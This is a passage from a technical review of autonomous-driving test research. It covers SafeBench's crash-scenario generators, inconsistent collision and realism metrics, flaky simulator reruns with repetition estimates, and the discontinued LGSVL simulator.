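Before selection, Learning to Collide, the only generator that used reinforcement learning, came last, well behind a grid search. Its worst result was on turning with an obstacle, the situation for which Ding and colleagues had developed it, where it caused a collision in 14% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the grid search. The SAC driver may have been harder to hit than the path-following controller. Careless reimplementation by rivals does not explain the result, since two of the developers of Learning to Collide also worked on SafeBench.

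Selection narrows the gap between the best and worst generators from 24.5 percentage points to 3.8. Learning to Collide moves up to second place because selection removes most of its failures. Selection kept only 13% of its turning scenarios, and 92% of those caused a collision. The figures before selection are therefore the ones to use for comparing generators.

Even those depend heavily on the driver. Every lane-change scenario that the grid search generated made at least two of the four drivers crash, but one driver crashed in only 32% of them.

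The versions of the drivers that SafeBench used for selection received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the forward speed, the turning speed, and a signal for a vehicle in front. They therefore could not detect a car coming from the side. All four generators caused collisions in at least 90% of vehicle-passing scenarios. A random generator might have done nearly as well against such limited drivers, but SafeBench did not include one.

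Xu and colleagues then scored the same four drivers on the selected scenarios. The TD3 driver's overall score fell from 0.830 in ordinary traffic to 0.518 in these scenarios. Some of that drop comes from the selection itself, because the scenarios were chosen for having made these same drivers crash. The SAC driver had the highest collision rate, 83%, which may be partly because some generators were trained against an SAC driver.

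### What has followed SafeBench

The 2022 scores are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the scenarios. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares a generator based on a language model with the original four and with ChatScene, using the same eight scenario types and 800 scenarios for each method.

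*ScenePilot* (2026) reports a mean collision rate of 89.3% and an overall score of 0.476 under the SafeBench protocol. The collision rate is an average over three drivers (SAC, PPO and TD3), so it is not directly comparable with the 81.1% in the table. To address the weakness of the original drivers, *ScenePilot* also generates 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's autopilot and replays them on several other systems, including TransFuser.

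Newer benchmarks mostly measure how well a system drives. Two of them, Bench2Drive and NeuroNCAP, do not compare crash-scenario generators as SafeBench does. Bench2Drive has 220 closed-loop routes with varied weather, traffic and maps, according to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). NeuroNCAP tests camera-based planners in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, with added disturbances meant to provoke unsafe driving, according to *CriticalScenes* (2026).

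### The same words for different measurements

Outside SafeBench, studies often use the same terms but different metrics. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted more than 160 metrics in 91 studies. They excluded some other metrics because the studies did not explain how to calculate them.

The studies in their survey use the collision rate to measure at least three different qualities. Thirteen use it for realism, where a lower rate is better because ordinary traffic rarely crashes. Ten use it for effectiveness, where a higher rate is better because the aim is to make the system under test fail. These opposite preferences make sense if the realism studies count accidental crashes among the surrounding vehicles and the effectiveness studies count crashes with the car under test. Two more studies use it for controllability, to check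 whether a scenario contains the collisions or the level of risk that the user asked for. Readers therefore can't tell whether a 30% collision rate is good unless they know which quality it measures.

*SaFeR* (2026) measures criticality, or how dangerous a scenario is, first by counting collisions with a car that repeats its recorded path without reacting. A high collision rate in this test shows that the attacker can reach the car's path, but not that a driving system would fail to brake. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), which like *Learning to Collide* focuses on how a scenario begins, counts both collisions and moments when the time-to-collision is below three seconds. Well-trained drivers crash so seldom that collisions alone would provide little data.

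Behaviour that raises a scenario's danger score can lower its realism score. *CCFM* (2026) compares the accelerations in generated and recorded traffic using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which one set of values would have to shift to match the other. If recorded accelerations are 0, 1 and 2 m/s² and generated ones are 1, 2 and 3, the distance is 1. Harsh acceleration by the attacker therefore tends to worsen a generator's realism score. *LD-Scene* (2025) counts stronger acceleration by the attacker in the generator's favour, as a sign of aggression, and judges realism by how often vehicles leave the road or collide and how smoothly the other vehicles drive. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), another survey, lists both kinds of realism measure, along with ratings by people.

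Measures of diversity vary just as much. *LD-Scene* measures how far apart vehicles end up in different versions of a scenario, while *CCFM* measures how evenly impacts are spread over the front, rear and sides of the car under test. A generator that caused only rear-end crashes, but in widely scattered places, would do well on the first measure and get the lowest possible score on the second. *DeepQTest* counts distinct commands, which would rank the generator differently again.

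### When the same scenario ends differently

Even with identical measures, two runs of the same scenario can give different results. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to it.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) checked whether repeating the same test gave different results in five set-ups. The study generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up, or 100 for TransFuser because its drives took 12 minutes, and ran every test ten times. It fixed the random seeds and the traffic lights, and made the simulator wait for the driving software at each step. A test failed the distance requirement if the car came within half a metre of another vehicle.

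| Set-up | Verdict on lane-keeping changed | Verdict on distance to vehicles changed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA with Pylot, a modular ADS | 1% | 6% |
| CARLA with TransFuser | 40% | 4% |
| CARLA with its built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver | 67% | 74% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1% | not tested |

Amini and colleagues found no randomness in the neural networks. They suspect the variation comes from small timing differences between the simulator and the driving software, the noise that both simulators add to camera images, and other road users. They watched the reruns of 40 flaky tests, and only one contained something physically impossible, a street that disappeared. In most of the others, the drives were plausible but different, so testers can't solve the problem by discarding broken simulations.

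The clearest result comes from Pylot. Over ten runs, 66 of its 1,000 tests failed the distance requirement at least once, but 64 of those also passed at least once, so a single run could have missed any of them. A search that ran each test only once found 19 failures.

The figures for the other two set-ups in this comparison are less reliable. With CARLA's autopilot, 645 tests failed at least once but only 66 had verdicts that varied between runs, so the other 579 must have failed every time. Yet the single-run search found no failures. With BeamNG, the number of flaky tests under each of the four requirements equals the number that failed at least once. If all 744 tests that failed on distance had also passed at least once in ten runs, a single run should have found at most about 670 failures, but it found 712. Amini and colleagues may have counted failing tests as flaky, in which case 74%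 is too high.

#### Does flakiness spoil comparisons?

Amini and colleagues conclude that relative comparisons between generators remain reliable despite flaky results, but absolute numbers of failures do not. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), however, warn in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* that flaky results can lead to wrong conclusions about which generator is better.

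If researchers repeat the whole search many times with each generator, random variation in how scenarios end mostly adds noise to both sets of results, which makes small differences harder to detect but doesn't favour either generator. Randomness is a bigger problem for methods that rely on the result of a single drive. A genetic algorithm may keep breeding from a scenario that scored well once by luck, and successful action sequences may no longer work when a method replays them.

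Rerunning tests shows which failures recur, but it can find fewer failing tests than running different tests for the same number of drives. The ten-run version in the study used 10,000 drives and the single-run version 1,000. At Pylot's rate of 19 failures per 1,000 drives, 10,000 different tests would have produced about 190 failures, compared with the 66 tests that failed when each ran ten times.

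Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 scenarios from CARLA's public leaderboard ten times each with TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser. In 40 of them (31.3%), the number of traffic violations varied between runs. This criterion is broader than a change from pass to fail, so the share is not directly comparable with those in the table. Collisions with other vehicles varied the most. At one junction, depending on the run, the car got through safely, became stuck facing another car, hit that car, or hit both it and a motorcyclist. The variation in the most variable scenario came from a bug. The car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA counted between zero and five collisions.

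Each of the 200 scenarios run in MetaDrive gave identical results each time it was repeated, down to the path of every vehicle. The driver was different, however, and MetaDrive is a lighter simulator, so a tester might have to give up visual detail to get this repeatability.

#### How many repetitions are enough

The answer depends on how often a scenario ends in a crash. If the probability is $p$ per run, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash is

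$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a crash, researchers need nine runs of a scenario that crashes 30% of the time, or 29 runs if it crashes 10% of the time. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment, which takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. Ideally, researchers would also run every generated scenario several times.

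Running a scenario ten times will usually reveal that it is flaky but give only a rough estimate of its crash rate. Five crashes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. These repetitions are needed in addition to the 10 to 20 runs of each generator that studies commonly report, because those runs measure how much the search varies, not whether a particular crash will recur. Replaying each of DeepQTest's 256 collisions ten times, at 20 seconds per replay, would take about 14 hours of simulated driving.

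To reduce reruns, Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, and reran only the tests it flagged. For Pylot this took 3,631 drives instead of 10,000, though the tests the search found were slightly less dangerous. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead suggests running a scenario in several simulators and trusting the result more where they agree. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still describes common simulators as deterministic in theory but not in practice.

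### The end of LGSVL

DeepCollision, DeepQTest and AVASTRA all ran in the LGSVL simulator, which neither flakiness study measured. LGSVL uses the Unity game engine, and Osikowicz and colleagues list game engines among the likely causes of flakiness because their makers may prioritize fast graphics over repeatability.

LG suspended development of the simulator on 1 January 2022 and planned no further releases or bug fixes. According to the minutes of the Autoware Foundation (2022), the company had moved its engineers to work of more strategic importance. LG left the source code online, but the last version, 2021.3, needs an LG cloud service to download maps and vehicles and to start a simulation. LG promised to make a reasonable effort to run that service only until 30 June 2022, and had no plans to publish the service's code.

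Volunteers began *SORA SVL*, a local replacement for the cloud service that LGSVL needs to connect and start. Research using LGSVL has continued, including experiments that Chen and colleagues published in 2026 on the search from near-conflicts to collisions. But repeating the DeepQTest experiments now requires Apollo 5.0, a compatible build of the simulator, the San Francisco map and a substitute for the cloud service. If the collision rate then differs from the original, the cause could be any of these, flakiness, or a flaw in the original study. Moving the experiment to CARLA would avoid the unsupported software, but it would also change the map, the physics and the sensors. It would therefore test whether the method works elsewhere rather than whether the original numbers were right.
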